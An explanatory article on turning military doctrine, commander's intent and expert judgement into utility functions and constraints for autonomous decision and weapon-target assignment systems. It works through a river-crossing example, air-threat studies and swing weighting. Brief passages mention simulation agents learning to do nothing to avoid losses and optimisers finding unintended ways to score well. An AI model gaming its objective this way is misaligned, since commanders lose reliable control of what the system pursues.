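# Encoding military doctrine and commander judgement as objectives for autonomous decision systems

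## What doctrine tells a commander, and what an algorithm needs

Encoding military doctrine and commander judgement means turning a force's published guidance and its commanders' experience into a form that a computer can calculate with. Armed forces need this when they want software to do more than display information, such as rank plans for an attack, assign drones to targets, or steer an uncrewed vehicle after its radio link has failed. Such software chooses between options, so it needs a standard for judging which are better. Armed forces already have a large literature on good decisions, but much of the difficulty arises because they wrote it for people.

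### Guidance that requires judgement

Doctrine is a force's published guidance on how to fight. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* (2022) uses NATO's definition of doctrine as the fundamental principles by which forces guide their actions in support of objectives. Under this definition, doctrine is "authoritative advice but requires judgement in application". The Australian Defence Force puts nearly the same reservation at the front of *Australian Military Power* (2024), the top publication in its four-level hierarchy (capstone, philosophical, integration and application), and of *Command* (2024), a philosophical-level text on how commanders should decide and give orders.

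Jackson (2013), in *The Roots of Military Doctrine*, calls the American version of this formula seemingly paradoxical. He treats doctrine as the most visible expression of a military's belief system, and he sorts manuals into four schools by how soldiers use them. Technical manuals serve as instructions, tactical manuals as training aids, operational manuals as guidance, and military strategic manuals as instruments for analysis. A programmer can encode a drill for loading a gun almost line by line, but an instrument for analysis has no fixed output to copy.

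Tactics are how units arrange themselves, move and fire in a particular fight. In Britain they have their own publications beneath the joint doctrine, some from NATO and some from the individual services. Much of this material can be expressed as numbers, which a planning program can easily store. The Australian Defence Force assigns ammunition usage, movement rates, fuel consumption and weapons effects to the "science of war", and leadership, complexity and uncertainty about the adversary to the art of war.

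The rest is harder to encode, as the British principles of war show. The ten principles include surprise, security, offensive action and economy of effort, and the UK Ministry of Defence warns against following them rigidly. "Selection and maintenance of the aim" always comes first, but the relative importance of the other nine depends on context. Some principles conflict with each other. For example, a commander who concentrates effort at one point must economise elsewhere. Commanders should also be willing to take risks but not to gamble, and the ministry doesn't specify where one becomes the other. To a computer scientist, this is a list of criteria without weights. Leaving out the weights is sensible, because those that suited one battle could be badly wrong in the next.

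Australian doctrine comes closer to a ranking. On operations, the Australian Defence Force generally puts the mission before personnel and personnel before resources. In training, it generally puts personnel first, then resources, then the mission. Without the word "generally", which the doctrine uses in both rankings, the operational ranking would require a commander to sacrifice any number of soldiers for the smallest gain in the chance of success, which no force wants. The importance of the mission should inform how much risk the commander accepts, but the doctrine doesn't specify how much risk a given level of importance justifies.

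### Orders, intent and rules of engagement

Doctrine covers operations in general, while an order covers one operation. Orders differ in how much they settle in advance. The Australian Defence Force describes a spectrum from prescriptive command, in which the commander issues detailed instructions and expects strict compliance, to mission command, in which the commander explains what to achieve and why, and subordinates work out how. The UK Ministry of Defence treats mission command as the command philosophy of the British forces. Australia also favours mission command, though the 2024 edition of its doctrine no longer treats it as the single model.

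Most commanders mix the two. The Australian text uses the battle of Hamel in 1918 as an example. Lieutenant General John Monash wanted tanks to lead the attack, while his subordinates wanted infantry behind a rolling barrage. Monash thought either would work and gave way to them. Once the fighting began, he insisted that everyone follow one plan, and the attack took 93 minutes.

Mission command depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state that lets subordinates act without further orders. The Australian Defence Force wants commanders to write it themselves, keep it to a few brief paragraphs, and deliver it face to face where they can, so that listeners can ask what a phrase means. Subordinates then brief the plan back to show they have understood it. Intent is one of the eight Australian principles of mission command; the others are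 competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, mission-style orders, disciplined initiative, risk acceptance and verification.

Of these, disciplined initiative looks most like a specification for an autonomous system. Subordinates follow the plan until it no longer fits the situation, then act to achieve the mission's purpose. They have a duty to do this, and the Australian Defence Force wants neglect of an opportunity to be censured more heavily than an honest and ethical error of judgement. Before departing from the plan, a subordinate should consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation, and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. Both questions are hard to compute because they depend on what other people are thinking and planning.

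Human armies have also found this hard. The historian David Stahel argues that the Prussian and German armies, usually credited with inventing mission command, understood and applied it unevenly and never had a golden age of it. The Australian Army Research Centre has published a response to his argument.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) compares the principles that several Western forces list and, citing earlier work by Bunker, rates whether each carries over to machines. Mutual trust gets a "no", because a commander may gain confidence in a machine but the machine cannot have confidence in the commander. Shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative get "yes and no", depending on context. Competence and risk acceptance get a "yes". These ratings are expert opinion and are not based on any trial, and the "yes" for risk acceptance looks too generous.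 The paper justifies it by the ability of machines to quantify risk, but estimating that a crossing has a 30 per cent chance of failure is different from deciding that 30 per cent is tolerable for this objective. The Australian text gives that decision to the commander who owns the risk.

Rules of engagement are orders that say when, where and against whom force may be used. The Australian Department of Defence describes them as orders from the Chief of the Defence Force that authorise and restrict what the force can do in a specific operation. In Britain they carry ministerial authority. The Iraq Inquiry, in *Military planning for the invasion, January to March 2003*, described a British compendium of 21 rules, each covering a different type of action and offering a range of options that starts at outright prohibition. Such a menu looks closer to something a machine could read than anything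 else a commander receives. But Carswell observes in the *International Review of the Red Cross* that the underlying treaty and customary law does not translate easily into coherent rules of engagement, even for human readers.

### What an algorithm needs

A utility function is a formula that gives each possible outcome a number, so that a program can compare outcomes and trade one off against another. Plans rarely have certain outcomes, so the program usually works with an average. For each action *a* it multiplies the utility *U* of every outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome if the force takes that action, and adds the products:

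EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

It then selects the action with the highest total.

A constraint is a condition that a decision must meet regardless of its utility. The program removes every action that breaks the constraint and compares only those that remain, so a gain elsewhere cannot make up for a breach. If no plan can guarantee that a bridge will survive, requiring certainty would rule out every plan, so the designer must set an acceptable probability of survival.

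A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. A page of if-then instructions is a policy, and so is a neural network that turns sensor readings into steering commands. A reward function calculates the score that a learning system learns to maximise during training.

Reward and utility are easy to confuse because both assign numbers to results, but they are usually used at different times. A planning program uses its utility function when it makes a decision. A trained system typically runs the policy that training produced, without using the reward again. That policy may include responses that scored well in the simulator but make no sense outside it.

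An objective leaves the choice of action to the system, while a policy fixes it in advance. A planner given an objective may find a route that no staff officer had thought of, but it may also find a way to score well that its designers would have forbidden if they had thought of it. With a hand-written policy, staff can read what the system will do at each trigger, but the policy's quality is limited by what its authors foresaw.

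The difference between doctrine for a commander and instructions for an algorithm resembles, up to a point, the difference between mission command and prescriptive command. A human subordinate fills the gaps in an order using training, shared doctrine and a sense of what would anger the commander, whereas an optimising program fills them with whatever raises its score.

The Australian Defence Force distinguishes analytical decision-making, which compares several options against set criteria, from intuitive decision-making, in which an experienced commander recognises the type of problem and takes the first satisfactory solution. Expected utility resembles the analytical approach, while intuition looks more like a policy. The Australian Defence Force considers intuition generally better suited to most tactical and operational decisions because time is short, although in practice commanders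 blend the two. A utility function may therefore describe a way of deciding that commanders under fire seldom use.

It also matters whether the system advises or acts. Hepworth and colleagues point out that some AI systems only describe the situation, for instance by merging sensor feeds into a shared picture, while others recommend courses of action or make decisions. For weapons, the most commonly cited test of autonomy, from a 2023 US Department of Defense directive, is whether the system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

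Human staff officers already advise commanders by giving honest recommendations, while the commander decides and remains accountable. An adviser, human or not, can leave a trade-off open by presenting two plans with the expected losses of each. If a system acts rather than advises, its designers or commander must settle the trade-off before it sets out. But an advisory program that displays only its top-ranked plan also settles the trade-off, and a commander with forty seconds to respond may have no practical way to reconsider it.

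### The river-crossing order

The running example is an invented order from a commander to a subordinate: "Seize the far bank by dawn, keep the bridge usable, avoid the village, preserve the force." A first attempt to sort its parts might look like this.

| Part of the order | Role | What a programmer still has to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Seize the far bank | Goal | How much of the bank, and held for how long? |
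| By dawn | Constraint | Is ten minutes late a failure, or a slightly worse success? |
| Keep the bridge usable | Constraint | Usable by infantry or by tanks, and with what probability? |
| Avoid the village | Constraint | May troops pass close by, or return fire from it? |
| Preserve the force | Preference | How many losses are too many? |
| Route, start time, smoke, boats or bridge, when to call it off | Discretion | Which of these may the system decide alone? |

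Another officer could sort it differently, because the same words can express a constraint or a preference. "Avoid the village" is a firm constraint if the commander is worried about the families living there, and the law and the rules of engagement would limit the use of force near the village anyway. If the commander only fears delay in narrow streets, it is a preference, and a sensible subordinate would drop it if the other road was flooded.

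By Australian standards, the order is also seriously defective because it states no purpose. If a brigade must drive across in the morning, the bridge is the point of the whole operation, and capturing the far bank is worth little if the bridge is wrecked. If the aim is to block an enemy retreat, the bank matters most and the bridge may be expendable. A human subordinate would ask which purpose the commander had in mind, but designers would have to build that query into a program.

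The order also gives no figure for how many losses the bank is worth. Commanders rarely supply one, and many would find the request distasteful. But any program that ranks a fast crossing with heavy losses against a slow one with light losses uses such a figure, even if no one wrote it down.

Three questions recur throughout this subject. The first is how people can encode the judgement that fills gaps like these. The second is how others should evaluate the result, when two competent commanders might have crossed in different places and the law requires only that a reasonable commander could have made the same decision. The third is who should be able to predict what the system will do.

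Forces want a machine's behaviour to be roughly predictable to the commander who sends it but not to the enemy, and these aims can conflict. Australia keeps its rules of engagement secret to make its forces harder to predict. The Nautilus Institute's *Rules of Engagement* reproduces the Department of Defence's explanation, given for its operation in Iraq in 2003, that an adversary who knew the precise limits on Australian force could endanger Australian lives. In his foreword to Jackson, Colonel Thomas Hanson retells a fable that circulated in the US Army in the 1980s, in which a Soviet general complains that nobody can plan against the Americans because they don't follow their own doctrine. Hanson took this as only partly a compliment, because he thought the attitude behind it had left many of the army's officers knowing little about their own doctrine.

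## How tactical judgement is drawn out of experts

In the mid-1990s, the Command Forces programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set out to build software that could play a company commander in battle simulations. The software had to plan an attack, give orders to its platoons and change the plan when events no longer matched it. *Knowledge Acquisition in Support of Artificial Intelligence* (Kleiner and Carey, 1996) reports an early obstacle, which was that Army manuals describe in general terms what a commander must do but don't cover the reasoning behind a decision. Elicitation supplies that reasoning by drawing out an expert's knowledge or preferences in a form that people can record and a computer can use.

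Kleiner and Carey, both retired Army officers working for a contractor, started from the Army's training plans, which already list the tasks each type of unit must perform and the standard for each. For every critical task, their team built a "decision module" that set out the decisions the commander faces, the paths between them, the information each one needs, and the orders or messages that should result. The variables came from an Army checklist of mission, enemy, troops, terrain and time. In one example, a company that has to cross a river without bridging equipment would have to look for a ford.

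The modules didn't specify which tasks a given mission needs. The training plans listed every task that might apply, and experienced officers chose among them using what they regarded as the art of war. The team tried dividing missions into phases by geography, which worked for attacks but not for defence, and then by time, which also failed for some missions. Finally, the team had the planner choose the culminating task, such as seizing the far bank of a river, and work backwards from it through weakening the enemy, moving into position and getting ready.

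Kleiner and Carey describe an officer who could plan the occupation of a battalion assembly area in under half an hour, but needed more than a week to write down how and why to do it in line with doctrine. They use the case to show how much patience drawing out expert judgement demands. It may also point to a deeper problem, since a week of research into doctrinal reasons could produce a justification that played no part in the original planning.

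Reviewers then checked each product two or three times, down to single words, and took out anything anecdotal or personal. Kleiner and Carey defend this by arguing that an officer's stories often explain what happened but not why, and that engineers new to the field may mistake a one-off solution for the norm. But the review could also remove whatever the best officers do differently from the manual. The specification called for human traits such as aggressiveness and willingness to take risks, and for a way to weight the checklist factors, but Kleiner and Carey publish no weights. They also require a plan to be acceptable, meaning that "the pain is worth the gain", but don't explain how a program should judge this.

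### Interviews about difficult incidents

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what people notice, infer and decide while they do a job. *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* (Kaempf, Miller and Wolf, 1993) studied anti-air warfare officers on a US Navy cruiser to identify the decisions they make, their mental strategies and the cues they need. Analysts also have to interpret what experts say in interviews. After Applied Research Associates (2009) interviewed 38 US Navy expeditionary personnel about their deployments, its analysts had to pick out the mental demands with the greatest effect on operations.

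In a critical-incident interview, the expert talks through one demanding event. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, used this method in a US Army study of 26 firefighters who had commanded at fires and averaged 23 years' experience. Each officer first told the whole story. The interviewer then arranged the events on a timeline and went back through them, asking at each decision point what information the officer had, what the options were, and why the officer chose the one they did.

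Many of the officers didn't think they had made any decisions. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) recounts that a fire chief began Klein's first such interview by saying "I don't make decisions" and explained that he just followed protocol. Klein and colleagues therefore counted a decision point wherever an officer could have acted differently, even if the officer had seen no alternative. They concede that this part of the analysis was largely inferential, and that introspection gives only indirect access to thought. To avoid leading the officers, they first asked whether the officers had deliberately compared options, and asked about other strategies only if they found no sign of this.

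Of the 156 decision points, fewer than 12 per cent showed any evidence that the officer had compared options side by side. In over 80 per cent, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and took the typical action for it. Klein and colleagues developed this finding into the recognition-primed decision model. As ShadowBox Training describes it, experts recognise a pattern, simulate the outcome in their heads and act quickly. An officer who had made many night river crossings might see low water and a quiet far bank, think at once of fording, imagine the first platoon wading across, and give the order if nothing goes wrong in the imagined crossing.

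To encode this kind of judgement, a programmer would build a library of situations, each with its identifying cues and usual response. The evidence from firefighters applies only partly to war, because firefighters don't face an enemy who may deliberately copy a familiar, harmless pattern.

After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the US Navy set up a research programme on tactical decisions under stress. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report an analysis of how a ship's captain and tactical action officer work together. When they assessed a situation, 87 per cent of their information handling was matching events to past experience, and 12 per cent was building a new story to explain the events. When they chose a response, they made 94 per cent of their selections by recognising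 an applicable tactic based on the rules of engagement. Choosing the response may therefore be easier to encode, since much of it exists as preplanned tactics, while deciding what a radar contact is depends more on experience. Shattuck and Miller note that the US Army included parts of this research in its 2003 command manual, FM 6-0.

### Inferring weights from judgements

Interviews depend on what experts can put into words. Policy capturing avoids this by not asking for reasons. Researchers show an expert many cases described by the same cues, record a judgement on each, and use regression to find the formula that best reproduces those judgements. In its simplest form the formula is:

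J = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ + e

J is the judgement, each x is the value of a cue, each b is the weight of that cue, b₀ is a starting value, and e is the part of the judgement that the formula does not reproduce.

Suppose an air-defence officer rates several dozen simulated aircraft from 1 (low threat) to 7 (high threat), and the regression gives this invented result:

threat = 1.0 + 1.5 × (no valid friend-or-foe reply) + 1.2 × (outside an airlane) + 0.4 × (speed in hundreds of knots)

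The reply cue equals 1 if the aircraft gives no valid reply and 0 otherwise, and the airlane cue equals 1 if it is outside an airlane and 0 otherwise. An aircraft flying at 400 knots outside an airlane, with no valid reply, scores 1.0 + 1.5 + 1.2 + 1.6 = 5.3. The same aircraft inside an airlane with a valid reply scores 2.6. The officer's ratings imply that a missing reply counts about as much as 400 knots of speed, though the officer may never have thought of it that way.

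The same method could recover the trade-off that the river-crossing order leaves out. If an officer's ratings of crossing plans fell by one point for each hour of delay and by half a point for each casualty, the officer would be treating an hour's delay as equal to two casualties. This ratio would hold only for plans like those in the exercise, and the officer might reject it after seeing it written down.

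The choice of cases affects the weights. In records of real flights, the fastest aircraft are often military, so a regression may be unable to separate the effect of speed from that of type. Researchers can solve this by varying the cues independently. For *Aggregating conclusive and inconclusive information*, Baranski and Petrusic (2010) gave participants in a simulated naval task ten pieces of information about a target on each of 36 trials. They systematically varied how many of the ten looked hostile, peaceful or inconclusive, and developed three models of how people combine such evidence. But varying the cues independently can also produce aircraft that don't exist, such as an airliner with a fighter's radar, and experts' ratings of these may reveal little about how they judge real ones.

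Designers can also set weights directly. A scoring rule in *Human Intuition and Decision-Making Systems (II)* gives each of nine air-threat cues between zero and two points, then doubles the score for the friend-or-foe reply because that cue is relatively important.

### The US Navy's air-threat studies

The Navy's stress programme produced a prototype display that ranked aircraft by threat, but experienced personnel found the ranking method too simple. The Navy then funded a series of studies on how its people judge threats. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises them. The participants had worked at sea in air-defence roles for an average of three and a half years, in the combat information centres of ships with the Aegis air-defence system. The researchers used interviews and task analysis, then experiments, then a computer model.

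Liebhaber and Feher identified 18 cues for assessing an aircraft, although participants typically used only 6 to 13 of them. The six most important, in order, were the aircraft's origin, its friend-or-foe reply, intelligence reports, altitude, closeness to an airlane, and radar emissions. Liebhaber and Feher calculated the cues' weights from how often and how early participants used each cue, rather than by regression, as in policy capturing. These weights measure attention, which can differ from influence. An officer might check a cue first on every aircraft because it is quick to read, yet seldom change a rating because of it. Liebhaber and Feher warn against relying too much on the first few cues when those have little effect on the overall rating.

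Participants seemed to start by guessing the type of aircraft, such as an airliner or a tactical military jet. Liebhaber and Feher call this guess a template. It determined which cues participants looked at, what values they expected and what threat rating they started from. They gave lower threat ratings to aircraft that fitted their expectations. In about 36 per cent of cases where a value didn't fit, they explained it in a way that reconciled it with the template. Liebhaber and Feher found no evidence that anyone switched to a different template.

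Liebhaber and Feher turned these findings into a set of rules:

1. Take the template for the suspected type of aircraft, with its baseline threat rating.
2. Compare the six most important cues with the values the template expects, and adjust the rating for each. For an aircraft near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating, and 500 knots adds 1.8.
3. Stop if all six values are as expected.
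4. Otherwise check further cues until the aircraft fits the template again or the cues run out.

The simple regression formula can mislead because it gives every knot of speed the same weight, whereas doubling the speed multiplies the speed adjustment by nine. The same value can also mean different things under different templates.

The researchers compared the algorithm's ratings with those of 17 experienced participants and found a correlation of 0.708, which means the two sets of ratings shared about half their variation. Liebhaber and Feher call this a successful validation and say the algorithm performed within the range of variability among the experts. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because the reported p-value of 0.022 implies only about ten data points if the test was the usual two-sided one. With ten points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about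 0.14 to 0.93. The ratings also came from the same study that had established the importance of the cues, so this wasn't an independent test. Even a high correlation would show only that the algorithm agrees with officers, who may themselves be wrong.

Air-defence officers told Liebhaber and Feher that threat is a fuzzy concept and that a numerical rating suggests more precision than it has. The researchers recommended showing officers "high", "medium" or "low" instead, though the algorithm calculates threat on a scale from 1 to 7.

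### Copied biases and averaged experts

A model fitted to experts' decisions can reproduce their mistakes as well as their skill. In simulated missions, Morrison and colleagues saw experienced teams keep their first assessment of an aircraft throughout a scenario regardless of new information. Teams also confused track numbers, recalling 7003 as 7033. Random slips like these go into a regression's error term, so the fitted model doesn't repeat them and can be more consistent than the person it copies. But if an officer always gives too much weight to old intelligence, the model will reproduce that bias.

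The Navy algorithm likewise copies a human shortcut, stopping after six cues if nothing looks wrong, as the participants did. This makes sense for a busy officer, but a computer could check all 18 in almost no extra time, and an attacker who imitated an airliner on those six cues would escape the remaining checks. Liebhaber and Feher wanted to reflect how officers think, which suits a display that officers have to understand but would be a poor reason to build the same shortcut into a weapon that acts alone.

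Morrison and colleagues used what they had learned from experts to design a display that would support officers' decisions, and deliberately avoided automating them. Eight expert teams each worked through two scenarios with the display and two without it. With the display, they identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. The module closest to automated recognition showed how closely an aircraft matched a template of known threats. The officers didn't like this module or use it as intended, and the designers dropped it from the next version.

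When experts disagree, averaging their answers can produce a judgement that none of them holds. Suppose half of a group of officers rate a silent aircraft 7 because they suspect an attack, and the other half rate it 1 because pilots on that route often forget to switch on their transponders. The average is 4, a medium threat. The error is easier to see with plans. If one officer would cross a river at a ford to the north and another at a ford to the south, the point halfway between them may be too deep to cross.

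Researchers can avoid such false compromises by fitting a separate model to each officer, but someone then has to decide whose model the system should use. Designers make the same choice when they match an algorithm to one person's attribute profile. Having experts review the output doesn't remove the problem, because the reviewers may disagree too. Disagreement also weakens the claim that an algorithm performs within the range of human experts, because a wider range is easier to fall within.

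## Utility functions that weigh mission, losses and harm

Policy capturing recovers the weights behind judgements that an officer has already made. A planning program has to apply weights to plans that nobody has judged yet, and the standard tool for this is multi-attribute utility. Designers list the objectives, score each plan on each objective from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), multiply every score by a weight, and add the results:

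U = Σ wᵢuᵢ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Each u is a plan's score on one objective, and each w is that objective's weight. The weights add up to 1. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, call this additive form the most commonly used model for decisions with several objectives.

### Three plans for the crossing

Suppose that staff have reduced the river-crossing order to three objectives and three plans, with these invented scores:

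| Plan | Mission | Own losses | Civilian harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal attack | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Flank attack | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The commander gives the mission a weight m and splits the rest equally, so own losses and civilian harm each get (1 − m)/2. The totals are:

- Frontal attack: 0.45 + 0.45m
- Flank attack: 0.75 − 0.05m
- Wait: 1 − 0.8m

The frontal attack scores highest when m is above 0.6, the flank attack when m is between one third and 0.6, and waiting when m is below one third. Waiting does well under a cautious weighting because troops who stay put take no casualties, and some agents in combat simulations have learned to do nothing for much the same reason.

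It's hard to say whether 0.6 is a high weight until the scales have units. Suppose the mission score is the probability of holding the far bank by dawn. The scale for own losses runs from 40 casualties (0) to none (1), and the scale for civilian harm runs from ten deaths (0) to none (1). On average, the frontal attack then causes 28 own casualties and four civilian deaths, and the flank attack causes eight own casualties and three civilian deaths.

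With m at 0.6, ten percentage points of success add 0.06 to the total and each casualty subtracts 0.005, so the commander is treating ten points as worth 12 casualties. With m at one third, ten points are worth only four casualties. The choice changes at these two rates. Compared with the flank attack, the frontal attack adds 20 points of success but causes 20 more casualties and one more civilian death.

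The equal split also makes one civilian death count as much as four military casualties, only because the civilian scale covers ten people and the military scale covers 40. The commander may never have considered that ratio, and "equal weights" sounds like a way to avoid choosing one.

### Swing weights

Parnell and Trainor find that many analysts set weights by asking how important each objective is, without considering how much the outcomes vary. They object that this kind of importance has no mathematical definition. In the crossing example, ignoring the range of outcomes can change which plan wins. Suppose staff raise the worst case from 40 casualties to 80 but keep the weights at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The plans are the same, but the frontal attack's score for losses rises from 0.3 to 0.65 and the flank attack's from 0.8 to 0.9. The frontal attack now wins by 0.763 to 0.750, whereas on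 the old scale it lost by 0.675 to 0.725.

Swing weighting prevents this by tying each weight to a specific range of outcomes. The analyst describes an imaginary plan that is worst on everything, with no chance of taking the bank, 40 casualties and ten civilian deaths. The commander picks the one they would most like to improve from worst to best, and that swing gets 100 points. The other swings get points relative to it. If the commander gives 100 to the mission and 50 to each of the others, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. When the worst case becomes 80 casualties, the swing on losses is twice as large and gets 100 points, which makes the weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The flank attack then leads again, by 0.78 to 0.74.

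For decisions with dozens of measures, Parnell and Trainor use a grid with importance along one side and range of variation along the other. A measure that is high on both must get more weight than any measure elsewhere in the grid. The US Army used the grid to compare about 100 installations for its 2005 round of base closures. Ewing, Tarantino and Parnell (2006), in *Use of Decision Analysis in the Army Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC)*, report that the closure commission accepted 95 per cent of the Army's recommendations. That suggests the reasoning stood up to scrutiny, though it can't show the weights were right. Three experienced analysts needed several hours just to define the grid, and a commander at a river bank wouldn't have that much time.

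### When objectives depend on each other

Adding the scores assumes that an improvement on one objective is worth the same whatever happens on the others. In the crossing, this means that saving ten soldiers is worth the same whether or not the force takes the bank. But a force that takes the bank and loses most of its soldiers may be unable to hold it, so saving soldiers could be worth more if the crossing succeeds.

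The assumption is harder to satisfy under uncertainty. In one coin-toss gamble, the force either succeeds with heavy losses or fails with none. In another, it either succeeds with no losses or fails with heavy ones. Both offer an even chance of success and an even chance of heavy losses, so an additive formula gives them the same total, but a commander who dreads losing soldiers for nothing would choose the first.

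When objectives depend on each other, designers can add a term that multiplies two scores, but each pair of objectives then needs its own weight, and ten objectives make 45 pairs. Ewing and colleagues instead built combined scales for interdependent attributes. *Creating Multi Objective Value Functions from Non-Independent Values*, a thesis on the same problem, includes matrices of values obtained directly from a Marine commander.

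When a utility function adds weighted terms for mission, losses and harm, a large enough gain on the mission can make up for any amount of civilian harm. Designers therefore keep prohibitions outside the sum, as constraints.

### Sending weights with the commander's intent

The Finnish Air Force has tried this method with serving officers. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Commander's Intent in a Chain of Command With Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, asked two air commanders to state their intent for two simulated air-defence operations and to weight three criteria: survival of their own aircraft, enemy aircraft destroyed, and missiles used. One group of staff officers planned from the written intent alone. Another group also had the weights and a model that ranked 2,041 possible plans. Experienced officers then flew both groups' plans in a simulator. The commanders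 rated how well each result matched their intent, but did not know how staff had produced the plan.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the commanders rated the weighted plans 4 or 5 and the ordinary plans 2 or 3. Across four simulated battles, each kind of plan destroyed a total of 60 enemy aircraft, but the weighted plans lost one friendly aircraft and used 82 missiles, while the ordinary plans lost eight aircraft and used 105 missiles.

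This evidence is encouraging but weak. Only two commanders took part, and both had helped choose the criteria. Different officers wrote the two sets of plans, so one group may have planned better. The commanders had also seen the losses before they gave their ratings, so they may have been rewarding a good result as much as faithfulness to their intent. Virtanen and colleagues call the test exploratory and don't claim that it generalises.

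The weights varied with the method used to elicit them. For the first operation, one commander's answers made survival 1.7 times as important as kills under swing weighting, but almost 16 times as important under SMART. Virtanen and colleagues suspect that the commander misapplied SMART. Parnell and Trainor quote two decision analysts who had rejected SMART in 1994 because it ignores the attributes' ranges. Even so, the same plan ranked first under all five methods for that commander's second operation.

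The Finnish weights also can't be used to work out how many missiles one aircraft is worth. Experts ranked the 2,041 plans on each criterion, and the model converted the ranks into scores. The weights therefore relate places in one ranking to places in another, and a difference of a few places might represent one aircraft or several.

### Weapon-target assignment

Air and missile defence planners have used objective functions of this kind for decades. In the weapon-target assignment problem, a defender has a limited stock of interceptors and must decide how many to fire at each incoming threat. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives the standard formula, which in its minimising form is:

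minimise Σᵢ aᵢ Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the value of target i, pᵢⱼ is the probability that one weapon of type j hits it, and xᵢⱼ is the number of such weapons fired at it. The product is the probability that every shot misses, so the sum is the expected value of the targets that survive. The total number of weapons of each type fired can't exceed the stock.

Suppose one missile is heading for a command post and another for a fuel depot. The defender has two interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of a hit, and gives each missile the value of the asset it threatens. If the command post is worth 10 and the depot 4, firing one interceptor at each missile leaves an expected loss of 3 + 1.2 = 4.2, while firing both at the missile heading for the command post leaves 0.9 + 4 = 4.9. A program that minimizes expected loss therefore defends both. If the depot is worth only 2, the expected losses become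 3.6 and 2.9, and the program leaves the depot undefended.

These values express the commander's priorities. In American practice, priorities come from a critical asset list, which ranks what needs protection, and a defended asset list, which selects what the available forces can protect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) covers developing both lists during planning, and U.S. Air Force doctrine links air-defence assets such as Patriot batteries to them. The formula needs more than a ranking, so someone has to turn the order into ratios. Both sets of values in the example rank the command post above the depot, but they lead to opposite decisions about the depot. This step is still needed when a language model handles the assignment problem, as in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), where the inputs include the priority of each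 defended asset.

How well a utility function works also depends on what it adds up. *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009) distinguishes subtractive defence, which minimises the value of the threats that get through, from preferential defence, which maximises the expected value of the assets that survive. The two agree when few threats are heading for each asset, but subtractive defence fails as that number grows.

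Suppose four missiles are heading for each of two air bases, any single hit destroys a base, and the defender has four interceptors, each with a 0.8 chance of stopping a missile. If the objective counts only missiles stopped, any four targets are equally good. But splitting the interceptors evenly leaves two missiles unopposed at each base, so both bases are lost. Using all four against the missiles heading for one base saves that base with a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

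Some versions add the cost of the weapons to the sum, which puts interceptors and assets on one scale. In the first example, the first interceptor fired at the missile heading for the command post reduces the expected loss by 7, the second by 2.1 and the third by 0.63. If an interceptor costs 1 on the same scale, the program keeps the third in reserve. Norkin also describes a method that avoids setting that price. It caps the total cost of the weapons, solves the problem again for different caps, and shows the commander what each extra amount of spending would achieve.

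*Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) notes that weapon-target assignment is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Much of the research concerns faster algorithms, which can find the best assignment for a given set of values but can't be used to check whether those values are sensible.

### The case for a common metric

DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, argue in the online magazine War on the Rocks that commanders should state such values for objectives and lives alike. All three were serving US Air Force officers. They divide a choice into four steps:

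1. List the alternatives.
2. Define the possible results of each.
3. Estimate how likely each result is.
4. Decide how much each result is worth.

One proposal would give the first three steps to machines, with occasional human input, and keep the fourth for people. The machine can compare success with deaths only if both are on one scale, so it isn't enough for the commander to call one good and the other bad. A commander can set that scale in advance, so the machine can still act quickly.

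In an example from DeWees and colleagues, destroying an enemy aircraft carrier earns 1,000 points and losing a fighter takes away 500. A commander whose preferences match these points should be indifferent between sinking one carrier with no losses and sinking two carriers for two fighters, since both score 1,000. If the commander strongly prefers one, DeWees and colleagues say the points need adjusting. But fixed points can't express every consistent preference. A commander might give up two fighters to sink the first carrier but not the second, or might value the last two fighters far more than the first two. The points for each carrier or fighter would then have to depend on how many had already been sunk or lost.

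The main objection to these utility functions is that military objectives and human lives have no common unit. *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* (Winter, 2018) examines this objection through the legal principle of proportionality, which prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. It cites the philosopher Michael Walzer, who found no ready way to reach a stable view of the values involved, and the lawyer Michael Schmitt, who thought people would agree on extreme cases but struggle with those in between.

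Winter, following Newton and May's book on proportionality, proposes counting both sides of the comparison in lives where possible. The advantage of destroying a tank becomes the lives the tank would otherwise have taken. This works best for a direct threat, such as a gun shelling a town. The value of a bridgehead in lives depends on how the rest of the campaign goes, so the method replaces a hard value judgement with a very uncertain forecast. Winter also recognises that the method doesn't settle how many serious injuries equal one death.

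He points out that governments already put a monetary value on life. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $9.6 million. That figure prices small reductions in risk across a large population, whose members often both pay for the safety measure and benefit from it. Villagers beside a bridge, by contrast, bear the risk while someone else benefits.

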